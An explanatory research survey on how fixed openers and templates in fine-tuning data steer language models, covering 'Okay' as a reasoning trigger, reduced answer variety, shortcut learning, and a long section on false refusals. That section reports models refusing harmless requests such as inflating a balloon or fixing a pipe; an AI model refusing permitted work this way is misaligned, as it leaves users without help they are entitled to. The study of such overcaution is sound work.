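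The evidence is weaker for openers specifically. The researchers describe the inserted words as a short prefix in the style of an aligned model, but the words differed from prompt to prompt, and the chat model could step in wherever the base model was unsure. Its words may therefore have supplied content as well as style. The method itself may also cause some of the drop in branching factor, since the chat model takes over exactly where the base model has the most options. Starting every answer with the same "Sure" would test the opener more directly. A low branching factor also doesn't mean that the base model is writing what an aligned model would write, or writing it well.

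### "Okay" as a switch

Reasoning models allow a more direct test, because researchers can change one word at the start and measure the effect on accuracy. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the opening "Okay" from DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen3 to public training sets built from such models' output, including OpenR1-Math-220k and OpenMathReasoning.

Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a reasoning trace. One tag opens the trace and another closes it. To turn reasoning off, the software inserts both tags with nothing between them, and the model goes straight to its answer. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested various combinations of tags and openers on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also counted how often the model wrote "wait", a common sign that it is checking or correcting itself.

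| Start of the answer | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy | "Wait" count on AIME |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Empty trace (reasoning off) | 21.3% | 37.5% | 447 |
| Normal reasoning | 71.6% | 60.9% | 40,342 |
| "Okay" with no reasoning tag | 72.7% | 59.3% | 40,407 |
| "Okay" after a made-up "reason" tag | 72.7% | 56.6% | 38,067 |
| Empty trace, then "Okay" | 55.3% | 47.3% | 19,360 |

The model evidently doesn't need the official tag to reason. But the third row alone doesn't show that "Okay" is responsible, because the researchers also removed the empty trace when they added the word. The first and last rows are a better comparison because both have the empty trace. Adding "Okay" there raises AIME accuracy by 34 points but doesn't restore full performance, perhaps because the empty trace still biases the model towards a short answer.

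Yang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice of opening word matters. They began Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with an empty trace, the "reason" tag and then a single word. With "Okay", accuracy was 92.3% and answers averaged 2,753 tokens. With "We", accuracy was 82.2% and answers averaged 1,104 tokens, close to the results with reasoning off (83.2% and 1,013 tokens).

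"We" did work on DASD-4B-Thinking, another Alibaba model, whose reasoning traces begin with "We need". In the same format, it raised accuracy from 82.4% with reasoning off to 88.8%, close to the 90.8% of normal reasoning. The ordinary meaning of "We" doesn't call for longer reasoning, so each model most likely learned its trigger from its training data. A test of "Okay" on DASD-4B would strengthen the evidence, but the published comparison doesn't include one. The two models also differ in ways other than their openers.

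The trigger's strength varies. On MATH-500, an empty trace plus "Okay" brought Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning to 89.4% accuracy, close to its normal 90.6%. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces recovered less than half of its lost accuracy. Qwen3-8B also recovered less than half on programming problems, where its accuracy rose from 40.8% to 49.7%, compared with 65.9% with normal reasoning.

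### Trigger or label?

Yang, Wang and colleagues first identified the triggers from attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. With normal reasoning, "Okay" received 3.18 times the average weight of the other tokens in the prompt. In DASD-4B, "We" received the most weight. But a token can receive a lot of attention without much affecting what the model writes, so these weights are only suggestive evidence.

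"Okay" might also just be a label for a familiar kind of text. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, studied a 7B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The model's 100 shortest traces on MATH-500 averaged 263 tokens and mostly began with "To" or "First", while its 100 longest averaged 24,389 tokens and mostly began with "Okay" or "Alright". The model may simply start differently on hard problems.

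Lin and colleagues tested this by making every trace start with "To". Across four benchmarks, the 7B model used 5.4 times fewer tokens, and a 32B version used 3.3 times fewer. The traces became direct, step-by-step solutions without the usual checking. The opener therefore affects length, but accuracy also fell, to 60% of its normal level for the 7B model and 68% for the 32B model.

The training data may explain why the two styles have different openers. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studies models trained on a mixture of answers from DeepSeek-V3, which reasons linearly, and DeepSeek-R1, which often backtracks. The first few tokens of these models' answers largely determine which style follows. On this account, "Okay" switches the style because it acts as a label for the part of the training data the model should imitate.

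A label should matter less once the model has plenty of other text to go by. After 200 tokens, a trace full of second thoughts is recognisable whatever its first word was. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, tested this on three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces:

1. They had a model start a trace with "Okay" or "Alright" and write at least 200 tokens.
2. They replaced the first token with "To" or "First" and left the next 199 tokens as they were.
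3. They let the model continue, and compared the remaining length with that of traces whose first word they had not changed.

On school-level word problems, the smallest model normally wrote another 1,461 tokens after its opener. When the opener was switched to "To", it wrote 419, and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. Both larger models also wrote far less. Changing a short opener to a long one had the opposite effect. The effect was smaller on programming problems, where the remaining text was only 5 to 13% shorter.

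Liu, Yan and colleagues then looked for where the first word made a difference by comparing the model's next-token probabilities under "First" and "Okay" at every position, with the rest of the text held constant. A tenth of the positions accounted for 69 to 82% of the total difference. When the researchers stopped the model from attending to the first word at the most sensitive positions, the gap in length between answers starting with "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51 to 96%. Blocking attention to the first word at every third position had less effect, although it involved more positions.

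This is much better evidence than attention weights alone, because it shows what happens when the model can't use the connection. It also makes the simplest version of the label account less likely, since the first word can outweigh 199 tokens of the other style. A model may learn to attend directly to the opener because the opener reliably predicted the style of the answer in training. But all three models learned from the same teacher, so the result may not apply to models with more varied training.

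An opener can only bring out abilities a model already has. Qwen3-8B did well on AIME after "Okay" because it had already learned to solve such problems. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of why models fail to recall facts, found that a generic opener did not help with open-ended factual questions, since it contains no information about the answer.

### What happens to variety

If training leaves a model with only a few openers, and those openers steer what follows, answers may become less varied in content as well as in wording. Tasks that ask for a random choice are convenient for measuring this because no valid answer is better than another. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, gave models 15 such tasks, including rolling a die and picking a prime number below 50. They started the answers with 100 different openers, from "Certainly,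 the number is" to "*drum roll* Your lucky number is:", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each pairing of opener and task. They repeated this at four stages in the training of OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3 8B.

In the base models, the opener made a large difference. When the task was to pick a digit, for example, one opener produced mostly 7s and another favoured 1. After SFT, all 100 openers led to nearly the same distribution of answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated the answers further on the numbers that were already popular.

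Samanta and colleagues compare this with crystallization, in which a liquid solidifies around a small seed crystal. Their seed is a distribution that the base model already produced with one of the openers. That part of the argument is less secure because they chose the seed afterwards, picking whichever of the 100 base distributions was closest to the results of SFT. With a six-sided die, 100 distributions would probably include a fairly close match anyway. They also report that a seed from one model family predicts the results in the other, but the families are not independent, since the developers of OLMo 2 fine-tuned it on a variant of the Tulu 3 data. The loss of variety doesn't depend on how they chose the seed.

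Fine-tuning makes the opener almost irrelevant in this case, yet it gives "Okay" a strong effect on the rest of the answer. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning preserves an opener's influence only where the training data links different openers to different kinds of answer. DeepSeek-style traces link "Okay" to long reasoning, but there is no reason to expect ordinary demonstrations to link "Bingo:" to one number and "Certainly" to another. No one has tested this explanation by training the same model on both kinds of data.

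Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, found that the opener often has little effect on whether an answer is right. On school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely first token an average probability of 65.3%, and its twentieth most likely about 0.0013%. It solved 87.7% of the problems when made to start with the most likely token and 85.4% when made to start with the twentieth. In the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B, less likely openers led to lower accuracy, but in the fine-tuned version accuracy was nearly the same for all of them.

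The opener affected how the model solved the problems. Kim and No removed the first token from each answer and measured how much the rest varied in meaning. Answers varied more when their openers were chosen at random from the top twenty than under ordinary sampling. Raising the temperature is a poor substitute for choosing openers at random. Even at a temperature of 2, the twentieth choice would appear in only about 1.4% of groups of eight answers, and every later step would also become more random.

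Reward-based training tends to make the favourite opener even more dominant. The usual methods give every token in a successful answer the same credit, even a first word that contributed nothing to the solution, and the most common opener appears in the most successful answers because it is common. Kim and No changed the procedure so that, during training, the model wrote an equal number of answers from each of four openers picked at random from its top twenty.

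After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 43.8% on four math tests, compared with 37.6% after the standard procedure. Two of the tests have only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on either adds 0.8 points to the average, but scores also rose for most of the other models and tests. In a separate experiment, varying the second token instead of the first gave a smaller gain. Removing the credit for the first token, without varying the openers, made almost no difference. The benefit therefore seems to come from the different solutions that follow unusual openers.

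Evidence from outside mathematics is more limited. *Moir* (2026) reports that when OLMo-2-7B-Instruct wrote text without a prompt, more than 52% of its outputs started with the same token, the chat-template marker for the assistant's turn. Placing one random token at the beginning reduced the share of the most common first token to 0.66%, but these texts were not answers to a user.

Some of the repetition may come from generating words in order. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model, which does this, with one that can fill in words in any order. Both were trained on simple children's stories. Only 3.3% of the ordinary model's stories had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the other model's. Many of the ordinary model's stories began "Once upon a time, there was a". But the other model also had a repetition penalty and a higher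 starting temperature, so the difference can't be attributed to word order alone.

Rewording the prompt can also make answers more varied. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found a reliable effect when it tried five alternative phrasings of prompts on twelve topics and fifteen models, but it did not settle whether the more varied answers were as good.

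## Why do models trained on a fixed refusal sentence refuse harmless requests?

One version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on refusals that open with an apology, declined to answer both "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" It apologised for being unable to explain anything potentially harmful and advised caution when handling balloons. A second version, trained on the same refusals with the apologies removed, warned that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous but explained how to inflate a balloon.

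In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) give these answers as an example of false refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, often because it is worded like a harmful one. They argue that the fixed refusal sentence is one cause. Two other research groups studied the prompts instead of the answers and found causes there too.

### Taking refusals apart

Kim and Kim started from a public set of safety demonstrations, which pair harmful requests with refusals. Of its 2,163 answers, 1,922 open with a refusal statement and then give a reason. One answer declines to give instructions for microwaving a fork, then explains that the metal can spark and start a fire.

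They sampled 256 of these demonstrations and had a larger model rewrite the answers in several ways, changing the wording as little as possible. Some versions moved the refusal statement to the middle or the end, and others kept only the statement or only the rationale. Two more versions had no statement and differed in how directly the rationale referred to the request. For a request about making counterfeit money, the request-specific rationale begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal", while the generic one mentions only "this kind of behavior".

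Kim and Kim mixed each version with the same 1,024 ordinary demonstrations from Alpaca and fine-tuned four base models on each mixture: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They chose base models so that earlier instruction training would not affect the comparison. They tested the models on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and two sets of harmless requests that sound alarming, XSTest-Safe and OKTest. Typical examples from the harmless sets are how to terminate a C program and where to shoot a good photo. The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

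| Refusals in the training data | XSTest-Safe (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Statement, then rationale | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Statement in the middle | 58 | 52 | 3 | 3 |
| Statement at the end | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Rationale only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Generic rationale only | 66 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
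| Request-specific rationale only | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

Moving the fixed refusal sentence from the beginning of the refusal to the end raised compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest-Safe from 39% to 60%. Removing the sentence raised compliance to 71%, and naming the requested action in the rationale raised it to 80%. The other three models complied with 37 to 49% of the requests when the sentence came first and 65 to 75% when trained on rationales alone.

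The effect of position is consistent with what happens with other openers. If every refusal starts with the same apology, the model's first word can determine whether it refuses, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. A rationale for refusing starts differently from one request to the next. To refuse the balloon question without a stock sentence, the model has to start by explaining what is wrong with blowing up a balloon, which little in its training makes likely.

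Length is a possible confounder, because the rationales averaged 361 characters and the bare statements 89. Kim and Kim trained another set of models on only the first sentence of each rationale, which averaged 98 characters. Llama trained this way complied with 74% of XSTest-Safe prompts, slightly more than when trained on full rationales. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts did not close the gap either.

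The same pattern appeared without any fine-tuning. Kim and Kim put a few sample conversations in the base model's prompt and let it imitate them. Llama answered 52% of the XSTest-Safe prompts when the sample refusals included a statement and a rationale, and 81% when they had only a rationale.

### The refusal or the repetition?

Either the meaning of a refusal sentence or its fixed wording could cause a model to refuse harmless requests. To test the effect of fixed wording alone, Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale. Adding this friendly phrase, which has nothing to do with safety, cut Llama's compliance on XSTest-Safe from 71% to 44%, close to the 39% for the model trained on ordinary refusals. Asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained on bare rationales explained how to use epoxy putty, while the model trained with the prefix warned that pipework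 can be dangerous and recommended a plumber.

Kim and Kim added the prefix "Thank you for asking!" to the refusals but not to the 1,024 ordinary answers, so in the training data it was as reliable a sign of a refusal as "I'm sorry". The experiment shows that a fixed phrase can make a model refuse harmless requests even if it contains no words of refusal, as long as it appears only in refusals. It doesn't show that a phrase common to all answers would have the same effect, which could be tested by adding the prefix to the ordinary answers too. The effect also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the prefix reduced compliance on OKTest only from 76% to 73%.

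The second control varied the wording of the refusal but kept its meaning. Kim and Kim wrote fifteen refusal statements, some formal and some sympathetic, such as "That's not something I can provide guidance on", and spread them over the 256 answers. Llama's compliance on XSTest-Safe rose from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% for rationales alone. Mistral improved by a similar amount, but it also answered 10% of AdvBench's harmful requests, up from 1%. Gemma stayed at 44%, and Qwen rose only from 37% to 43%.

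Varying the wording is therefore an unreliable remedy. With fifteen statements and 256 answers, each statement still appears about seventeen times, nearly always in a refusal. The model has more phrases to learn, but each still allows it to refuse before writing anything about the request.

### First words and risky words

Kim and Kim also measured how widely the models spread probability across possible first tokens. The table gives the average entropy over 250 prompts of each kind and, as with the branching factor, the equivalent number of plausible tokens.

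| Prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B | Entropy, statement and rationale | Plausible first tokens | Entropy, rationale only | Plausible first tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful (AdvBench) | 0.04 | 1.0 | 1.11 | 3.0 |
| Alarming but harmless (XSTest-Safe) | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary (AlpacaEval) | 0.62 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 2.1 |

Openings were almost entirely predictable on harmful prompts, as one would expect after training on refusals that all start alike. The XSTest-Safe row is more informative. Its prompts are as harmless as the ordinary ones, but the openings from the model trained on statements were much more predictable, and more than half of them were refusals. The other three models showed the same pattern.

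Kim and Kim measured how much each word in a prompt mattered by replacing the words one at a time with a neutral filler and recording how much the entropy of the first token changed. They then labeled the most influential words by hand as risky, meaningful or irrelevant. In a question about killing a Python process, for example, "kill" would count as risky and "Python process" as meaningful. For the model trained on statements, the influential words were risky in 48 of 79 XSTest-Safe prompts, irrelevant in 24 and meaningful in 7. For the model trained on rationales, they were meaningful in 78 of the 79. The difference was about as large on OKTest.

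Those counts depend on human judgement, and Kim and Kim report no measure of agreement between raters. The method may also exaggerate the difference. If a model is almost certain of its first word, replacing most of the words in the prompt will hardly change the entropy, so only the few words whose replacement could overturn the refusal stand out.

A training experiment is better evidence that models use risky words as a shortcut. Kim and Kim chose five words, "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and trained five variants of each model, one for each word. In each variant, the refusal statement appeared only in answers to prompts containing that word, about 51 of the 256. The other refusals gave only a rationale. They then tested the models on 50 new, harmless questions for each word.

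Llama's compliance on harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72% when the statement accompanied "shoot" in training, but stayed at 88 to 90% when it accompanied another word. Compliance on "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when the statement accompanied "money", but it also fell to 42% in all four variants in which the statement accompanied a different word. The difference between 36% and 42% is three answers out of 50, so most of the drop on money questions came from having the statement somewhere in the data rather than from pairing it with "money".

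Results from the other models support a mixed explanation. For each of the five words in each of the four models, compliance was lowest, or tied for lowest, in the variant that paired the statement with that word, so the pairing does matter. But average compliance over all the questions also fell by 4 to 13 percentage points in every variant, although only a fifth of the refusals contained the statement.

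### Harmless parts of harmful requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines the parts of a harmful request other than its risky words. One example asks for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors endorse a product as if they were real customers. The deception is harmful, but "Can you help me", making a video and endorsing a product are not. SFT pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the harmless parts can become cues for refusing too. The paper calls these cues refusal triggers.

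To isolate the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove only the harm. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. If GPT-4o would not answer the rewritten prompt, they tried again. They made three paraphrases of each prompt, progressively less like the original. The loosest version of the filing-cabinet request is only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

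They trained on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · L_harmful + (1 − α) · L_harmless

The first loss uses harmful prompts paired with refusals, and the second uses harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. The starting model was a version of Llama 3 that other developers had tuned to stop refusing. Before safety training, it refused 3.6% of the rewritten, harmless prompts. After training with α = 1, it refused all of them, as expected, because that setting trains the model only on refusals.

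At α = 0.2, which gives harmless data most of the weight, the model refused 71% of the rewritten prompts and 45% of the loosest paraphrases, compared with 2% of those paraphrases before training. Refusals became less common as the prompts moved away from the training data, but they remained frequent even when much of the original wording was gone. In a separate test on ordinary user requests, the requests that a trained Llama 2 model refused produced internal activations closer to those produced by the triggers than the requests it answered did.

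If harmless cues cause the problem, developers could train the model on the same cues paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general harmless demonstrations from Alpaca with 248 harmless demonstrations built from the cues. The Llama 3 model refused 95.75% of the school-level maths problems in GSM8K when trained with the Alpaca data, and 0.99% when trained with the cue-based data. On requests for database queries, where words such as "drop" and "inject" are routine, refusals fell from 99.1% to 5.4%.

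After training on the matched data, the model still refused 21% of ordinary user requests, up from 5% before safety training. It also answered 8% of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test, compared with 1.4% after training with Alpaca. Close matching seems to matter, since demonstrations built from looser paraphrases raised refusals of ordinary requests to between 55% and 60%.

The choice of harmless data probably doesn't fully explain why one of Xue and colleagues' models refused 95.75% of GSM8K maths problems after training on 22,000 helpful answers from Alpaca. Their three other set-ups with Alpaca used different models or training methods, and the refusal rates were 0%, 30% and 51%. Kim and Kim's Llama model was trained on only 1,024 Alpaca demonstrations and on refusals that began with a fixed statement, yet it solved 57% of GSM8K. However, its prompt included eight worked examples,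 which could have discouraged refusals. Something else in Xue and colleagues' most extreme set-up, such as how training balanced the two losses, may have contributed to its high refusal rate.

### Separating similar prompts before training

Lu and colleagues attribute the spread of refusals to the model representing harmless prompts similarly to harmful ones. They trained three models on 20,000 Alpaca demonstrations and 1,000 refusals. As training went on, the models refused more of both the harmful prompts and the harmless ones that resembled them. By the time the two larger models refused over 90% of harmful prompts, they also refused more than 20% of the harmless lookalikes.

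The similarity kernel measures how far training on one prompt carries over to another. For the 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless lookalikes that Lu and colleagues tracked, the kernel between the two kinds was high from the start and stayed high throughout SFT. Ordinary safety training therefore taught the model to refuse without making the two kinds of prompt any more distinct.

Their remedy is an extra stage before safety training, which uses a technique called contrastive learning:

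1. They collect 250 alarming but harmless prompts and 500 harmful ones, without any answers.
2. They compare the activations that pairs of prompts produce at a middle layer of the model. Training makes two prompts of the same kind more alike and two prompts of different kinds less alike, with the strongest push for the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. The later layers stay frozen.
3. They carry out the usual SFT with refusals.

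The link between activations and the kernel K is an inequality. If h and h′ are the activations for two prompts at the chosen layer, then

‖K(x′, x)‖ ≤ c · h′ᵀQh + a small error

where c is a constant and the matrix Q weights the comparison. The bound holds under several assumptions, including that the model behaves almost linearly near its current state. Pushing the activations apart lowers the upper limit on K, but K could in principle stay where it was below that limit. Lu and colleagues therefore measured it as well, and found that it had fallen substantially between harmful prompts and their lookalikes.

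After the contrastive stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a test of false refusals that the stage had not used, compared with 34% after ordinary safety training. Llama-3-8B rose from 59% to 85%. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell by only one or two points. Adding the 250 harmless prompts, with helpful answers, to ordinary SFT raised Qwen only to 53% and left Llama at 59%. However, the extra stage lowered Llama's accuracy on a set of science questions from 45% to 39%, and a model acting as judge slightly preferred the answers of the version without it.

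### How the explanations fit together

These accounts mostly describe different parts of one process. In the learning-dynamics formula, the similarity between two prompts determines how much training on a refusal to one affects the response to the other. Harmful requests resemble harmless ones partly because some of their wording is itself harmless. When every refusal opens with the same phrase, each one raises the probability of the same first token.

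The three experiments also reduced false refusals in different ways. Kim and Kim kept the prompts and rewrote the answers, Xue and colleagues replaced the harmless demonstrations, and Lu and colleagues changed the model's activations before training it on any refusals. Rewriting the answers doubled Llama's compliance on XSTest-Safe, so overlap between prompts can't be the only cause. The fixed sentence can't be the only cause either, because the model trained on rationales alone still failed on 29% of the same prompts.

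None of the three groups combined the remedies. Request-specific rationales and matched harmless data might help with different prompts, in which case the gains would add up, or they might fix the same easy cases.

### Counting false refusals

Lu and colleagues used five tests, all made up of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Test | Prompts | Written by | Checked by |
|---|---:|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | People | Experts |
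| OKTest | 300 | GPT-4 | People |
| CoCoNot | 379 | People, then GPT-4 | Models and people |
| OR-Bench | 1,319 | Mixtral 8×7B | Several models |
| PHTest | 3,269 | AutoDAN, an automatic prompt generator | GPT-4 |

People and programs wrote the prompts in these tests to provoke mistaken refusals, so a model that refuses 40% of them doesn't necessarily refuse 40% of what users ask. Lu and colleagues also used XSTest in their contrastive training stage, so their high scores on it are weak evidence of how well their training works on new prompts.

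The results depend as much on how researchers recognise a refusal as on which prompts they choose. Xue and colleagues searched answers for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and Lu and colleagues used a similar filter for false refusals. Such a filter misses any refusal that has no stock phrase. It would count the suggestion to call a plumber as a helpful answer. It would also underestimate the safety of a model trained on rationales alone, because "It is highly illegal and dangerous" contains no apology and would count as compliance. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that keyword counts may miss such distinctions.

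Kim and Kim used a language model to judge whether answers were refusals. Under their strict rule for harmless requests, any answer with an apology, disclaimer or ethical warning counts as a refusal, even if the requested information follows. For example, a model asked how to shoot a goal in football apologised that, as an AI language model, it had no physical abilities, and then gave some tips, which counts as a refusal under this rule.

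The strict rule agreed well with human raters, who followed similar instructions, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret. The strict judge counted 71% of XSTest-Safe answers from the Llama model trained on rationales as compliant, and a more lenient judge counted 81%. Kim and Kim published results from both judges only for that model. A model trained on refusal statements is more likely to apologise before helping, so the lenient judge might well have raised its score by more. Some of the gap between 39% and 71% may therefore reflect needless apologies rather than missing answers.

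### How far do the results extend?

Increasing model size beyond 7 to 9 billion parameters doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Kim and Kim repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-70B, it answered 50% of XSTest-Safe prompts after training on statements with rationales and 75% after training on rationales alone. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 42% and 79%.

Adding more refusals did not help either. As the number of safety demonstrations grew from 256 to 2,048, Llama's compliance on XSTest-Safe stayed at about 70% with rationales alone, fell from 39% to 35% with statements and rationales, and fell from 48% to 16% with statements alone. A developer who tries to make a model safer by adding thousands of identical one-line refusals could make false refusals much more common.

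Even 2,048 demonstrations is a small number, and Kim and Kim used only SFT, whereas commercial developers add reward-based training and far more data. Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of XSTest-Safe, more than any version Kim and Kim trained from the same base model, and complied with only 7% of AdvBench and 4% of MaliciousInstruct. Meta hasn't released its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it used fixed refusals and offset their effects or avoided them altogether. Either way, safety training doesn't inevitably cause false refusals on this scale.

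A more serious worry is that removing the refusal statement makes a model less safe. Llama's compliance with the 100 prompts in MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6%, a difference of four answers that shrank to two with GPT-5.1 as the judge. But the increase was fairly consistent across four models and four sizes of safety dataset. Training on rationales alone led to more compliance than training on rationales and refusal statements together in 13 of 16 comparisons, and to less in only two. The largest gap was 12% against 3%, for Mistral with 512 safety demonstrations.

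On four tests with disguised harmful requests, the models trained on rationales did about as well as the others, or very slightly better. Training on rationales therefore probably makes models slightly worse at handling direct harmful requests, but there is no sign that it does so for disguised ones. Keeping the fixed refusal sentence also has risks, because people can more easily get around refusals that depend mainly on the first few words of an answer.

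### What developers ask for now

Filtering refusals out of the training data removes the habit of refusing, but the model then answers harmful requests too. Developers have to decide what a good refusal looks like, and OpenAI has changed its public position on this. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that some categories of request "require refusal or extra caution". By October, its *Model Spec* (2025) called for "refusal or safe completion" instead. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

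A safe completion gives as much help as the safety rules allow. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain the change from hard refusals with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered the more neutrally worded request in full but replied to the blunter one, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Relying on wording can therefore lead a model to answer too generously as well as to refuse harmless requests.

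The new training still begins with SFT, but the demonstrations now cover three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly. For restricted subjects, it gives general guidance without operational detail. When it cannot safely help at all, it declines politely, gives a brief rationale and suggests alternatives. Reward-based training then scores each response for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two:

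r = h · s

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request has helpfulness h = 1 and safety s = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so it might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the problem and offers a useful alternative might have h = 0.6 and a reward of 0.6. The model can no longer rely on the stock sentence for a good reward, because some more informative response nearly always scores higher.

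Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe otherwise. For openly malicious prompts, its safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition. Human reviewers, who didn't have to follow that scale, found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's.

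OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter public account, reports that the company used the method for the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5. Other developers may be adopting a similar approach. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training favoured more helpful responses that also followed the company's policies.

These experiments didn't measure whether refusals became less repetitive, and a rule that every refusal should contain a polite decline, a short reason and some alternatives is itself a template. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks request opens with "Sorry—I can't help with detailed, actionable instructions", explains why, and later introduces a list with "I can still help safely by". This reply is far more useful than o3's single sentence, but it still puts the refusal first, the position that caused the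 most false refusals in Kim and Kim's models.

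## Do models learn the template in place of the task?

Prompts in fine-tuning data also reuse stock wording. FlanV2, a large public collection of such data, puts questions and answers from existing datasets into a fixed set of prompt templates. A model trained on such data might learn the task, a rule that works only while the wording stays the same, or both. Most of the experiments suggest that models usually learn a good deal of both, rather than the template alone. How often they follow the surface pattern when it conflicts with the task varies.

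### Clues left by annotators

The problem is older than chatbots. In natural language inference, a classic test of language understanding, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed paid annotators a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

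Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done little better than the 34% it would get by always guessing the most common label, but it got 67% because the annotators' writing habits hinted at the label. To contradict a premise, they often added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a hypothesis that might be true, they added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". That phrase appears in an example in the annotators' guidelines, so the instructions may have started some of the habits.

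Models that saw both sentences benefited from these clues but had also learned more than them. The best of three scored 93.4% on the items that the premise-blind classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest, still far above chance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) tested a small, newer model, which scored 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% with the premise. Clues in the hypothesis could therefore account for about half of that model's lead over random guessing.

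Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many failures of this kind have the same cause. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned the locations and ignored the shapes. Sorting by location and sorting by shape both work perfectly on the training data, so the problem showed up only on pictures with the shapes in new places, and more pictures of the same kind could not have exposed it.

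### "Ambiance" as a sign of praise

Language models also pick up planted shortcuts. In one experiment from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4 and kept only the positive reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance and the negative reviews that didn't. They then fine-tuned models on 2,019 of these reviews to output the score. A model could do well on this data by judging the sentiment or by checking whether the review mentioned ambiance.

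To see which rule the models had learned, Africa and Mani tested them on 4,279 reviews that break the pattern, such as complaints about the ambiance. On average, the models followed the cue on 40.3% of these reviews. That is a high error rate, but the models still didn't follow the cue most of the time, even though it had been right in every training example. The figure may also overstate the cue's influence, because it leaves out runs in which fine-tuning failed to produce the effect. There is also no comparable figure for models trained without the pattern, which would misread some reviews too.

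An ordinary test could easily miss the problem. Suppose a model follows the cue on 40.3% of the reviews that break the pattern and makes no other mistakes. It would get only about 2% of a company's reviews wrong if 5% of them break the pattern, but about 20% wrong if half of them do.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, ran a similar experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct and did train a comparison model without the pattern. On reviews that reversed the pattern, the comparison model was more accurate than the model trained with it. They then named the cue in the training prompts, instructing the model to score reviews higher if they mention ambiance, and left this instruction out at test time. The best version of the instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy, while instructions that named an irrelevant concept, such as food, did much worse.

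This fits how SFT works. If an instruction already makes high scores likely for reviews that mention ambiance, training on those scores produces only small updates and is less likely to change how the model scores reviews without that instruction. Consistent with this, instructions that brought out the bias more strongly before training protected against it better (a correlation of 0.90).

### When grammar goes with a subject

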